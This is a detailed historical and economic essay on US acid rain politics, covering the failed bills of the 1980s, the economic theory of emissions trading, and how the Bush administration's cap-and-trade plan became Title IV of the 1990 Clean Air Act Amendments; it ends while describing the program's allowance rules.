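# Acid rain, the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and market-based remedies

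## Acid rain and the failed bills of 1977 to 1988

Acid rain is rain, snow or dust that air pollution has made acidic. In the United States, most of the pollution came from coal-burning power plants. Congress tried throughout the 1980s to limit it and failed every time. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to cut power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level. The amendments set a fixed national total of emissions and divided it into permits that companies could buy and sell, an approach the federal government had never used on such a scale. George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, proposed the scheme, and a Democratic Congress passed it.

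The market design may have won over conservatives who would have fought ordinary regulation. Alternatively, ideology may never have been the main obstacle, and the law may have passed because other things had changed. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the success elsewhere, including those who want rules on artificial intelligence that both parties could accept. This section begins with the decade of failed bills because they left a record of who opposed acid rain controls and why.

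### From smokestack to lake

When coal burns, its sulfur combines with oxygen to form sulfur dioxide. In the atmosphere, this gas turns into sulfuric acid, while nitrogen oxides, which also come from burning fuel, turn into nitric acid. The acids fall in rain and snow or settle as dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. The economists Joskow and Schmalensee write in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that concern centered mainly on the Adirondack Mountains of New York, New England and southeastern Canada, where critics of the power plants blamed acid rain for damage to trees and aquatic life. Soils in the Northeast can neutralize little acid, and the prevailing winds blow toward them from the Midwest.

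The Midwest had the largest sources of sulfur dioxide. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) puts national emissions in 1980 at about 25.9 million tons, including 17.5 million from power plants. About two-thirds of the power plants' share came from ten states, which *The Political Economy of Acid Rain* (Meyer and Yandle, 1987) lists as Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan, Missouri, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, West Virginia and Wisconsin.

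Federal law had made the long-distance problem worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the air and left the states to meet them in each locality. A taller smokestack could bring a district within the limit by spreading the gas more widely, which lowered its concentration near the ground without removing any sulfur. Some states required tall stacks for this reason, and a few stacks reached 1,000 feet. Gas from tall stacks also stayed aloft longer and had more time to become sulfates and sulfuric acid, so the stacks increased the total amount of acid that fell as well as moving it elsewhere. In 1977 Congress sharply restricted the use of tall stacks to meet the limits. In 1984 the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, still judged that the Clean Air Act had not been effective against pollution that crossed state and national borders.

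Most low-sulfur coal is in the West, in states such as Wyoming, Montana and Colorado. Most high-sulfur coal is in the Midwest, and the East has a mixture. A Midwestern utility that wanted to emit less sulfur had two main options. It could buy low-sulfur coal from farther away, at a freight cost that fell during the 1980s after railroad deregulation, or it could keep burning local coal and install a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas before it leaves the stack. Switching coal was usually cheaper, but it took work away from miners in places like Ohio and Illinois. Installing scrubbers protected those jobs but raised everyone's electricity bills. Almost every later dispute over acid rain legislation involved this choice.

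### Prescriptive rules and tradable permits

Before 1990, most federal air pollution rules were prescriptive, setting an emission limit or a required technology for each source. Critics called this approach "command-and-control", a label that Chan and colleagues find somewhat pejorative because it suggests Soviet planning. The limits usually applied to a rate, such as pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) in the fuel. Because a rate limit does not cap total emissions, they can rise when plants burn more coal, even if every plant obeys the law.

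A market-based instrument puts a price on the harm, through a tax or tradable permits, and lets each firm choose its response. Congress adopted the permit form, called cap-and-trade, in 1990. The government caps the total tons that all plants may emit in a year and issues permits that add up to the cap. At the end of the year each plant hands in one permit for every ton it has emitted. Plants can sell spare permits, and those that run short must buy more or cut their emissions.

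The savings come from shifting cuts to the plants that can make them most cheaply. For example, two plants must each cut emissions by 1,000 tons, which costs one plant $100 a ton and the other $500 a ton. The total cost is $600,000 if each plant makes its own cut, but $200,000 if the first plant cuts all 2,000 tons.

Permits give both owners a reason to arrange this. Suppose a permit sells for $300. The cheaper plant spends an extra $100,000 to cut its second thousand tons, sells the 1,000 permits this frees for $300,000, and gains $200,000. The other plant pays that $300,000 instead of spending $500,000 on its own equipment, so it also gains $200,000. Any price between $100 and $500 would leave both better off; the price only determines how they divide the $400,000 saving.

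Each further ton removed usually costs a plant more than the last. Trading then continues until the last ton removed costs the same at every plant and no further swap can save money. The regulator does not need to know any plant's costs for this to happen. *Markets for Clean Air* (Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues, 2000) traces the theoretical argument to the economist J. H. Dales, who made it in 1968. Before 1990 the federal government had tried emissions trading only in limited experiments.

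The total cost of cutting emissions is separate from who pays it. If the government took 1,000 permits from the plant in the example that can cut emissions more cheaply and gave them to the other plant at no charge, the first plant would have to cut 2,000 tons at its own expense. The total cost would still be $200,000, but one owner would pay all of it. Trading can therefore lower the cost of clean air, but it leaves politicians to decide how to divide that cost, which they fought over for most of the 1980s.

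### The scrubber rule of 1977

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, acid rain was not yet an issue. Coal plants built since the early 1970s could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, and a utility could meet that limit by burning clean western coal. The 1977 amendments and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation implementing them ended this option for new plants. A coal plant built after 1978 also had to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that its fuel would otherwise have produced, or 70 percent if its emissions stayed below 0.6 pounds. Because washing coal removes at most about 40 percent of its sulfur, every new coal plant needed a scrubber, including plants next to the cleanest coal in the country.

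The rule makes sense as a bargain among its supporters, an alliance that the Brookings Institution economist Crandall describes in *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984). Environmental groups got a stricter standard that was hard to evade, because a utility could not fake the installation of a $200 million scrubber and no later government was likely to have it torn out. Legislators from the high-sulfur coal states got protection for their mines, because a utility that had to scrub anyway had little reason to pay for cleaner coal. The older industrial states of the Midwest and Northeast got relief from competition, since the requirement applied to new plants and most new plants were going up elsewhere. A 1978 EPA study estimated that the rule would raise electricity rates by as much as 11 percent in the Southwest and by 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest.

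The results for air quality were poor. New plants had become so expensive that utilities kept running their old ones, which had much looser limits. Joskow and Schmalensee calculate that by 1985, 83 percent of power plants' sulfur dioxide came from generating units that did not meet even the 1971 standard for new plants. Crandall cites a 1979 federal study in which a stricter scrubbing percentage raised both costs and emissions because it slowed the replacement of old boilers, even if the scrubbers worked perfectly. He was a critic of the policy and wrote to persuade, but Joskow and Schmalensee give much the same account.

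The scrubber mandate was about as rigid as environmental regulation gets, and coal producers supported it for that reason. They would have lost customers under a rule that let utilities choose how to cut emissions. Their support doesn't fit well with the idea that the left favored prescriptive rules and the right favored market methods.

The same alliance did not want acid rain controls, which would have to cover old plants in the Midwest. The 1977 law had protected those plants and the coal that many of them burned.

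### Seventy bills and no law

Pressure to act grew after 1977 from environmental groups, the Northeastern states and especially Canada, whose government blamed the United States for more than half of the acid rain falling on its lakes. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, a University of Pittsburgh case study by McCauley, Barron and Coleman, counts more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989, none of which passed. The typical bill would have cut annual emissions by 6 to 12 million tons from the 1980 level, mostly at the dirtiest existing plants.

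By 1983 Congress had moved on from whether to have controls to how strict they should be and who should pay, according to *Congress in 1983*, Rosenbaum's (1984) survey of that year's environmental legislation. Everyone seemed to accept some kind of federal subsidy. The Midwestern states wanted a nationwide tax to fund it. The Northeast wanted the states with the largest polluters to pay, and the West, which suffered less from acid rain, wanted the cost confined to the central and eastern states. The high-sulfur coal states wanted a ban on switching to western coal.

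Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, wanted polluters to bear the cost. His committee approved a bill in 1982 that never became law. It would have required a cut of 8 million tons by 1995, on top of the reductions already due under state plans, with each utility's customers paying for its share. Crandall put the cost at about $5 billion a year. The consulting firm ICF estimated that Ohio, Indiana and Illinois would lose 55 percent of their future coal production as utilities turned to cleaner fuel.

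Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman of California and Gerry Sikorski of Minnesota, tried to win support for emission cuts by compensating those who would lose from them. Their bill, H.R. 3400 of 1983, which reached a vote the next year as H.R. 5314, required emissions to fall by 10 million tons from the 1980 level. Each state had to cut much of what its utilities emitted above 1.2 pounds per million Btu. The fifty dirtiest plants in 31 eastern states had to install scrubbers, which protected the market for high-sulfur coal. A tax of one mill, or a tenth of a cent, on every kilowatt-hour of non-nuclear electricity in the 48 contiguous states would cover 90 percent of the cost of these scrubbers, and any money left over would help utilities pay for the rest of their cuts.

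The subsidy would have reduced the rate increases but not eliminated them. Meyer and Yandle report an analysis by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in which electricity bills in Indiana rose by as much as 19 percent without the tax and 12.9 percent with it. Crandall estimates that rates in Ohio and Kentucky would still have gone up by 8 to 10 percent. Waxman's subcommittee held hearings on the proposal in New York, Minneapolis and Indianapolis; the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Acid rain control*, the record of those hearings, covers 36 witnesses. In May 1984 the subcommittee rejected the bill by 10 votes to 9, with a congressman from Ohio casting the deciding vote. The idea returned the following month in the House of Representatives' *H. R. 5970* (1984), again with a fee on power generation meant to supply 90 percent of the funds, but that bill also failed.

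The difficulty was partly financial. The Congressional Budget Office's *Curbing Acid Rain* (1984) analyzed a similar plan for the 31 eastern states. The plan would cut emissions by 8 million tons by 1996, require scrubbers or comparable equipment at every plant above a set emission rate, rule out switching to cleaner coal, and charge a fee that would start at one mill and rise to three. It would cost about $33 billion in 1983 dollars between 1992 and 2005, and the fee would raise $28 billion of that. The table compares the projected rise in electricity prices in several states with Joskow and Schmalensee's figures for emissions from those states' power plants in the mid-1980s.

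| State | Sulfur dioxide from power plants (thousand tons a year) | Pounds per resident | Price rise in 1996 without the fee | Price rise in 1996 with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 957 | 382 | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Wisconsin | 373 | 156 | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Indiana | 1,520 | 551 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Ohio | 2,303 | 426 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| West Virginia | 963 | 1,030 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| New York | 397 | 45 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
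| Connecticut | 61 | 38 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Vermont | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The fee would have halved the price increase in Missouri and Indiana but more than tripled it in Vermont, where power plants emitted almost nothing and people were complaining about other states' smoke. Even so, prices would have risen far more in Indiana and Missouri than in New England. Senators from either region could defend a vote against the plan to their constituents. Western legislators had a simpler objection to a national tax, which Crandall summed up as their constituents paying the Midwest for the benefit of the East.

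The Budget Office also tested a version that let plants within a state trade reductions, so that those with low costs did more and those with high costs did less, as in the two-plant example. Trading would have lowered the total cost from $33 billion to $25 billion, and no state's prices would have risen by more than 3.5 percent in 1996. Saving about a quarter of the cost would have eased the quarrel over who should pay, although the remaining $25 billion still had to be paid.

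Sikorski tried again in 1986 with broader support. The Los Angeles Times, in *Bipartisan Acid Rain Control Bill Introduced in House*, reported that the new bill, H.R. 4567, had 150 co-sponsors and proposed no major federal spending. It called for a 10-million-ton cut by 1997, let the states decide how to achieve it, and included an interest subsidy to hold down electricity bills. "Without a doubt, the acid rain train is leaving the station," Sikorski said. The bill grew to 171 co-sponsors but died without a vote in the full committee.

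### The men who could say no

John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, became chairman of that committee, Energy and Commerce, in 1981. He held back every bill that would open up the Clean Air Act, mainly because any such bill was likely to bring tighter limits on car exhaust, and he represented the car industry's home state. As late as 1988, his committee had not sent a single acid rain bill to the House floor, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1988 Scorecard Vote* (1988). The League, an environmental group that rates members of Congress, had no floor vote on acid rain to use, so it rated them on whether they had supported a letter to Dingell written by Bruce Vento, a Minnesota Democrat, and Bill Green, a New York Republican.

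In the Senate, Joskow and Schmalensee assign the same role to Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader. His state had the highest emissions per resident in the country and sold high-sulfur coal to power plants elsewhere, so acid rain controls threatened it on both counts. But Byrd could keep a bill off the floor only from 1987, when the Democrats regained the Senate and he became majority leader. In 1984, when Stafford's committee approved an acid rain bill for a second time, the majority leader was Howard Baker, a Republican from Tennessee, another of the ten heaviest-emitting states. That bill did not reach the floor either. Baker's home state does not prove his motives, but Byrd's role cannot explain why bills failed throughout the decade.

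President Ronald Reagan opposed acid rain controls because he regarded industry as overtaxed and overregulated. Early in his first term he ordered agencies to follow new procedures before issuing major rules, and he put his vice president, George H. W. Bush, in charge of a task force on regulatory relief that questioned many of the EPA's regulations. Under his first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, the agency's budget fell from $1.25 billion to $826 million. Officials in his budget office doubted that air pollution was a serious problem. When Canada pressed for limits, Reagan endorsed a $500 million program to demonstrate cleaner ways of burning coal but refused to accept controls on emissions. *Playing Games with Acid Rain* (1987), in Sports Illustrated, quoted Sikorski calling the president "the most powerful American opponent of acid rain controls".

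Rosenbaum, writing after Reagan's third year in office, blamed a deadlock in Congress between coal and utility interests and the clean air lobby, and thought it was wrong to blame the White House. Congress was defying the president on other environmental questions: it restored money that he had tried to cut, restricted his leasing of public lands and moved ahead with a hazardous waste law without his guidance. Rosenbaum found no environmental bill that fear of a veto had kept from the floor that year. A friendlier president would have helped, but the acid rain bills were failing in committee.

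### Region, party and ideology

Support for controls crossed party lines. Meyer and Yandle's list of the major acid rain bills from 1981 to 1986 names fourteen sponsors, seven Republicans and seven Democrats. The Republicans include Stafford, Silvio Conte of Massachusetts and Dick Cheney of Wyoming, the future vice president, whose state mined low-sulfur coal. Only one of the fourteen, William Proxmire of Wisconsin, came from the ten heaviest-emitting states. The League of Conservation Voters' *Acid Rain Control* names two Democrats and two Republicans as the lead sponsors of the 1986 bill. Sponsors are self-selected, and a handful of Northeastern moderates cannot speak for the Republican party. Still, if opposition had been mainly a matter of conservative principle, the list should lean further to one side.

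Committee votes are a better test because members who would rather stay silent have to take a position. Stafford's Republican-controlled committee approved its 1984 bill 16 to 2, while the Democratic-controlled House subcommittee rejected the Waxman–Sikorski bill by one vote. Rosenbaum had noticed the year before that Republicans such as Stafford offered the best hope for a strong acid rain bill and Democrats such as Dingell the least.

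Party mattered in the House subcommittee. Meyer and Yandle analyzed its 19 votes with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. Among members whose states had the same share of national emissions, Democrats were about 81 percentage points more likely than Republicans to vote yes. For each additional percentage point of the nation's sulfur dioxide that a state's utilities emitted, the predicted chance of a yes vote fell by about 6 points. Ohio's utilities emitted at least 8 percent of the national total, enough to offset more than half of the party difference. Party made no detectable difference in the 18 Senate votes.

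Meyer and Yandle also included each member's rating from the League of Conservation Voters as a measure of ideology. It had no significant effect, and they concluded that economic interest had crowded out ideology. Their evidence is too thin for that conclusion. Nineteen votes are too few for a model with nine explanatory factors, and when they switched to a method better suited to yes-or-no votes, the party effect in the House was no longer statistically significant. A member's environmental rating is also likely to correlate with party, so a regression that includes both may attribute an effect of ideology to party. Meyer and Yandle worked in a tradition that expects legislators to follow economic interests, and they thanked the chemical company DuPont for supporting their research. The data support a more modest claim, that House Republicans were less supportive of controls than Democrats,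 and that members of either party from high-emitting states were less supportive still.

McCauley and colleagues reach a similar judgment from interviews and press reports. Democrats and Republicans across the Midwest accepted the argument of coal producers and utilities that further controls would ruin them. The partisan conflict was between Reagan and other pro-business Republicans on one side and an environmental lobby that leaned Democratic on the other. Money, exemptions or a cheaper program could in principle win over regional opponents. The administration was harder to satisfy because its officials doubted that the problem was serious and disliked new regulation as such, and a subsidy for Ohio's electricity customers addressed neither objection.

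It is hard to tell from these years whether a market-based bill would have answered them, because Congress never voted on a pure one, only on mixtures. Joskow and Schmalensee note that many of the failed bills were more flexible than traditional regulation, for instance in setting limits for a whole state instead of for each plant. Both of the bills that went to a committee vote in 1984 allowed polluters to trade some reductions, and the House version allowed trades across state lines. The trading provisions attracted no visible conservative support, and other parts of the bills left little room for trading. To protect high-sulfur coal, the Senate bill barred utilities from meeting their targets by switching to cleaner coal, often the cheapest method, and the House bill required the fifty largest polluters to install scrubbers whatever the cost.

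## How emissions trading became the White House proposal, 1988 to 1989

The trading clauses in the 1984 bills drew on an idea economists had been developing since 1960. Until then, their standard remedy for pollution was a tax, which Hahn and Stavins (1991) trace to the British economist A. C. Pigou in 1920. A tax fixes the price of polluting and lets polluters decide how much to emit, while cap-and-trade fixes total emissions and lets the market set the price.

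Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a dispute over pollution is a dispute over who owns a right. Suppose a mill's waste costs a fishery downstream $300 a year, and a filter would cost the mill $200. If the fishery owns the right to clean water, the mill buys the filter because compensation would cost more. If the mill owns the right to discharge waste, the fishery can offer it $250 to install the filter, and both are better off. The river ends up clean either way, and ownership of the right determines only who pays. Fullerton (2001) explains that the firm faces the same incentive whether it must pay damages or forgoes a payment from its victim. The argument assumes clear rights and easy bargaining, and acid rain met neither condition because hundreds of power plants were affecting lakes and forests across two countries.

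Thomas Crocker applied this reasoning to air pollution in 1966. A regulator who sets a limit for each factory has to find out what control would cost each one, and the factories have reason to exaggerate. If they had to bid for rights to emit, the regulator could learn their costs from the bids. In 1968 J. H. Dales, a Canadian writing mainly about water, added a working design in which a public board would set a region's total pollution and run the market.

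In 1972 W. David Montgomery published a mathematical proof that a competitive market in pollution licenses minimizes the total cost no matter who receives the licenses at the start, as in the two-plant example. He also considered location. If a ton of sulfur dioxide from Ohio harms an Adirondack lake more than a ton from Florida, the two should not trade one for one. Montgomery proposed a separate license for the pollution reaching each affected place, so a plant would need several licenses to operate. A single national market is much simpler, but its trades can leave pollution concentrated in certain places, called hot spots.

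### Offsets, bubbles and leaded gasoline

The EPA turned to trading in the 1970s because many cities failed to meet the national air standards, and a strict reading of the law would have kept new factories out of them. From 1976 the agency let a new factory open in such a city if it secured an "offset", a larger cut in emissions from plants already there. From 1979 it also allowed "bubbles", which let a company exceed the limit at one smokestack as long as the plant's total emissions fell.

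Most of this trading took place inside single companies, and the old limits on each source still applied. Brian McLean, a former director of the EPA's acid rain division interviewed by McCauley and colleagues, judged that the programs merely made the existing system more flexible. E. Donald Elliott, the agency's general counsel from 1989 to 1991, writes in *Lessons From Implementing the 1990 CAA Amendments* (Elliott, 2010) that research attributed the failures of earlier trading programs to high transaction costs and too much government review.

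Trading worked better for leaded gasoline. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the rules permitted could sell the difference to another refinery, which could then use more. Tightening limits forced the lead out, and trading made the change cheaper, saving more than $200 million by the EPA's estimate. *Two Cheers for Bush's Clean Air Plan* (1989), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives trading too much credit when it attributes a cut of more than 94 percent in gasoline lead to the program. The paper's figures for lead emissions start in 1978, four years before refineries could trade.

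C. Boyden Gray, counsel to Vice President Bush, had worked on the lead phaseout. In 1986 he read a Wall Street Journal article by Fred Krupp, the president of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which urged environmentalists to work with business. He invited Krupp to lunch at the White House the same day. According to Gray's deputy, John Schmitz, Gray later used negotiations with Canada as an occasion to have the Office of Management and Budget study emissions trading for sulfur dioxide. President Reagan still opposed any controls at the time.

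### Project 88

Scientists founded EDF in 1967 to fight the pesticide DDT in court. By the 1980s it also employed economists, which was unusual for an environmental group, and one of them, Dan Dudek, had been studying market incentives. Krupp remembers the leader of another group calling economics "an advanced form of brain disease".

Two members of EDF's board, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, were married to senators. John Heinz was a Republican from Pennsylvania, which mined high-sulfur coal, and Tim Wirth was a Democrat from Colorado, which mined low-sulfur coal. The two men had been friends since school. In May 1988 the couples complained that neither presidential candidate would say much about the environment, and decided to commission a report that might force the subject into the debates. The senators raised $100,000 in a day. By mid-June they had hired Robert Stavins, a former EDF economist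 who was finishing a doctorate at Harvard.

Stavins recruited specialists on topics from the greenhouse effect to toxic waste and had a draft ready by August 10. The senators' aides then spent weeks removing material that could hurt their employers. Russ Shay, one of Wirth's aides, said that economists care about net gains, while politicians care about who wins and who loses. Heinz nevertheless let the report recommend a shift from Appalachian coal to cleaner western coal, even though this went against his Senate record and the United Mine Workers had just endorsed him for reelection.

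The finished report, *Project 88* (Stavins, 1988), proposed tradable permits to reduce acid rain but did not specify how many tons of emissions the country should cut. That omission made it easier for a Republican and a Democrat to sign, and it left the hardest decision to the next president.

### Why Bush took up acid rain

Bush trailed Michael Dukakis, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, through the summer of 1988. His campaign wanted two or three issues that would show swing voters he was not a copy of Reagan, and chose the environment as one. Robert Grady, Bush's chief speechwriter, told McCauley and colleagues that the campaign expected the election to turn on six heavily suburban states. In New Jersey, one of the six, the plan was "to get to the left on the environment".

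On August 31, on the shore of Lake Erie, Bush said that the time for study had ended and promised to cut sulfur dioxide by "millions of tons" on a fixed timetable. The next day he took reporters on a boat tour of the polluted harbor in Boston, Dukakis's state capital. Dukakis protested that Bush had stood by while the Reagan administration tried to dismantle environmental programs, and the League of Conservation Voters gave Bush a D for his record. Gray replied that Bush had disagreed with Reagan over acid rain while serving under him.

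Project 88 can't have prompted this promise. Stavins sent the senators his second draft on the day of the Lake Erie speech, and they did not release the report until October 5. By then Bush had publicly committed to controls, largely for electoral reasons, according to his aides. The method was still undecided. A week after the election, Gray told The New York Times that Bush would seek to use market incentives, including trading in pollution rights.

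It is hard to tell how much of that was due to Project 88. The University of Pittsburgh's case study gives Heinz a large role, as one would expect from a study produced in partnership with two Heinz philanthropies and based on interviews with participants almost twenty years later. Elliott adds that Bush's officials deliberately let EDF have the credit for political reasons, although EDF had not invented the idea. Gray's interest in sulfur trading also predated the report. The report's clearest contribution was political cover. Roger Porter, who ran the drafting of the bill, recalled sending skeptical Democrats to read Project 88 so that they would not see trading as merely the administration's idea.

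### Inside Porter's group

Porter was Bush's assistant for economic and domestic policy, and his group usually had no more than 15 members. They included Gray, Grady and William Reilly, a conservationist whom Bush had chosen to run the EPA. Porter says the president wanted market incentives in the plan from the start.

Some EPA officials did not support emissions trading. Schmitz recalls that they had a map of the big Midwestern power plants and already knew what equipment they wanted on each. They judged trading by whether it would get that equipment installed, whereas the White House wanted to leave the choice to the plants' owners. The two sides also fought over cost estimates. Gray brought in Greg McRae, an engineer from the California Institute of Technology with better computer models of smog than the EPA's, to show that the agency was not the only source of expertise. Krupp thought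 that the officials were protecting their power, since prescriptive rules let them pick which technologies would succeed.

Schmitz and Krupp were on the winning side of this argument, and the EPA was less united than they suggest. Reilly credited EPA staff with having the necessary analysis ready when the group began work. The agency's policy office had also commissioned the estimate that best supported trading. In that estimate, from March 1989, the consulting firm ICF calculated that cutting 9 million tons would cost utilities $6–7 billion a year under prescriptive rules and $3.3 billion even with very limited trading.

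Such an estimate depends on which policy one assumes the government would otherwise have adopted. When the White House later claimed savings of up to half, it was comparing its plan with proposals that required specific technologies. Part of that saving came from letting utilities buy cleaner coal instead of scrubbers, which an ordinary emission limit would also have allowed. The figures were therefore good evidence against a scrubber mandate, but weaker evidence of the value of trading itself.

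By early June the group had two options left, a cut of 8 million tons by 1995 or one of 10 million tons by 2000. Neither required a particular technology, so both would push utilities toward low-sulfur coal. The United Mine Workers expected the smaller cut to break a dozen coal contracts and the larger one to break 50. On June 5 Bush discussed the remaining decisions with legislators. Heinz was the only senator there from a coal state. The White House had also invited Robert Byrd of West Virginia, but he was managing a debate on the Senate floor. Bush chose the 10-million-ton cut.

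Grady later described the plan as forming a new coalition of the Northeast, which wanted less acid rain; the Western states, which did not want to pay for the East's cleanup; low-sulfur coal producers; and people who wanted less government interference in markets. The losers were the mine workers' union and the Midwest. Joe Goffman of EDF suspected that the White House had counted votes, seen that the low-sulfur side was stronger in Congress, and used permits to promote a plan that favored it. Trading was therefore never a neutral method. A Wyoming senator's vote for it could reflect either faith in markets or the state's interest in selling low-sulfur coal.

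### The speech and the exchange

Bush announced the plan in the East Room of the White House on June 12, 1989. According to the transcript from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989), he promised to be firm about what industry must achieve but let it decide how, because "business understands its business better than we do". He thanked Project 88 and EDF by name.

A White House fact sheet (1989) described a plan with two phases. In the first, 107 plants in 18 states would meet a limit of 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, cutting emissions by 5 million tons by the end of 1995. Plants could trade only within a state or a single utility system. In the second phase, the limit would tighten to about 1.2 pounds, bringing the total cut to 10 million tons by 2000, and plants could trade across state lines. Utilities could also substitute cuts in nitrogen oxides for cuts in sulfur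 dioxide, or the reverse. The White House estimated the cost at $700 million a year in the first phase and $3.8 billion in the second, which would raise the nation's electricity bill by a little over 2 percent.

Environmental groups had spent years pursuing what some of them called the "Holy Grail" of acid rain, a 10-million-ton reduction and a cap on total emissions. Bush offered them both. The reduction was no larger than in the Waxman–Sikorski bill of 1983, and both plans measured it from 1980, so cuts made since then counted toward it. The cap was the bigger gain, because limits on emission rates had never held down the total. In return, the administration got emissions trading, its preferred method. Trading made compliance cheaper, which made a strict target tolerable to a Republican White House, and environmentalists put up with trading because it came with that target.

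This bargain was never a signed agreement. Elliott recalls that industry pushed for a "soft cap" and that EDF threatened to withdraw its support unless the limit was firm. He believes the cap might otherwise have been weaker.

Most other environmental groups had no part in the deal and distrusted it. Krupp says that the Clean Air Coalition, their alliance, debated a motion at its national meeting to censure EDF for talking to Republicans and advocating a market system that the others expected to be full of loopholes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a leading environmental law group, opposed the trading program the whole time it was before Congress, although its lawyers later advocated cap-and-trade.

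Reilly later complained that the coalition had called the bill weak for tactical reasons, even though it contained the cut they had demanded. But the coalition's chairman, Richard Ayres, acknowledged strong provisions on acid rain and directed his criticism at the plans for urban smog, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Calls for 50% Acid Rain Cut by 2000*.

### A right to pollute

Some of the resistance was moral. At a lunch in Washington, the chair of the Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest environmental groups, called tradable permits immoral because they would create a right to pollute. Heinz replied that companies had always had that right and would now have to pay for it. They would not necessarily have to buy permits, since a government can give them away, as Congress largely did in 1990. But even a free permit puts a price on pollution, because a company that uses it gives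 up the chance to sell it.

Steven Kelman, a political scientist, had developed the objection in 1981. He argued that a government condemns conduct when it bans it and fines offenders, but treats it as acceptable for anyone willing to pay when it charges a fee. Kelman feared that pricing pollution would weaken the conviction that polluting is wrong. He had also interviewed congressional staff, environmentalists and industry representatives about pollution charges, and found that the first two groups rarely discussed efficiency. They divided along ideological lines, with Democratic staff and many environmentalists opposed. The people he interviewed were giving opinions about charges, not voting, but their answers suggest that the choice of instrument stirred ideological feeling and that much of the resistance on this subject came from the left.

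The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar case in The New York Times in December 1997, during the debate over a global carbon market. He wrote that letting countries buy the right to pollute was like letting people pay to litter. He also worried that rich countries would buy their way out of a sacrifice everyone should share. Sandel later accepted that, unlike littering, emitting carbon dioxide is wrong only in excess. His point about shared sacrifice is also weaker for a market within one country.

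Supporters of trading answered that ordinary regulation also permits pollution. Wirth told environmentalists that the country was not going to choose zero pollution, so the decision was how much to allow and where. In *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* (2023), the legal scholar Hajin Kim argues that critics tend to compare a market with a complete ban, when ordinary rules also allow some pollution, usually without charge. For example, a plant that emits 1.1 pounds under a 1.2-pound limit pays nothing for the damage those emissions cause.

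Kim also tested Kelman's prediction on more than 2,300 Americans. They read about an invented pollutant called malzene, and Kim randomly varied whether the government had left it alone, limited it, taxed it or set up a cap-and-trade program. People who read about cap-and-trade condemned the pollution about as strongly as those who read about a limit, and the results ruled out a drop in condemnation of more than roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the cap-and-trade group, 65 percent thought a company obeying the rules was still morally bad, compared with 44 percent of those who read about a limit.

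The experiment had participants read once about a fictional chemical, so it cannot show how decades of trading would affect public attitudes. It also does not address the objection that pollution markets are wrong whatever their effects, and 82 percent of participants thought such markets were morally wrong. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher 2024) raises another concern, that paying people to pollute less may crowd out their moral reasons for doing so. The objection to pollution markets still had political force in 2020, when more than 70 environmental justice groups opposed a leading candidate to run the EPA, largely because she had defended California's carbon market.

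### Conservatives give two cheers

The Heritage Foundation published an assessment of Bush's plan in July 1989. It praised the trading of emission rights as a bold step and did not object to cutting 10 million tons. It criticized the acid rain section for making the market too small, because the first phase barred most interstate trades and the plan apparently did not let new plants trade with old ones. It also asked Congress to make sure that EPA regulations would not hinder the market.

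*Two Cheers for Bush's Clean Air Plan* criticized the rest of the bill, which would have tightened controls on smog and toxic chemicals, arguing that existing law was generally sufficient for these pollutants. For toxics, Bush proposed to base the standards on the best available technology, the sort of rule that trading was meant to replace. Reilly put the cost of the whole plan at $14–19 billion a year once it was fully in effect. The acid rain program accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of that, so most of the cost came from measures that conservatives had less reason to like.

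Wirth, a Democrat, backed cap-and-trade in those years, and Republican support for it had limits. Elliott therefore oversimplifies when he remembers the Republican party endorsing it while Democrats and most environmental groups opposed it. Porter worried that many Republicans would see the ambitious targets as a return to the heavy-handed policies of the 1970s. Before Heinz met with The Wall Street Journal, his staff warned him that the paper's editors might distrust the idea because EDF and Wirth were behind it, and because many businesses were reluctant to accept any federal intervention. The staff wrote that "we're doomed" if market incentives failed with that audience.

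Even economists who favored trading could question how much the country spent on the environment. Robert Hahn, whom Heinz's staff had counted as an ally on the Council of Economic Advisers, observed in 1990 that people were hotly debating whether the country was getting its money's worth. Surveys found that two in three Americans wanted to spend more on controlling acid rain and toxic waste, but he wondered whether they would still want to once they saw the price.

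## The rules of the 1990 program and who received the allowances

Bush's plan became law on November 15, 1990, as the Acid Rain Program, Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments. Congress kept the two phases and the national cap but moved the start of each phase forward by a year, to 1995 and 2000. It dropped the limits on interstate trading in the first phase, and instead of letting sulfur dioxide cuts be swapped for nitrogen oxide cuts, it ordered only a study of the idea. It also wrote some thirty provisions for dividing up the permits, which the law calls allowances.

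### How the program works

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the program, an allowance lets its holder emit one ton of sulfur dioxide in a specified year or any later year. Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999 and covered 261 of the country's dirtiest generating units, at 110 power plants in 21 states. Each unit could produce at least 100 megawatts and had emitted at least 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of fuel. Together, the units received about 5.7 million allowances a year. Phase II began in 2000 and covers nearly every power plant that burns fossil fuel in the 48 contiguous states.

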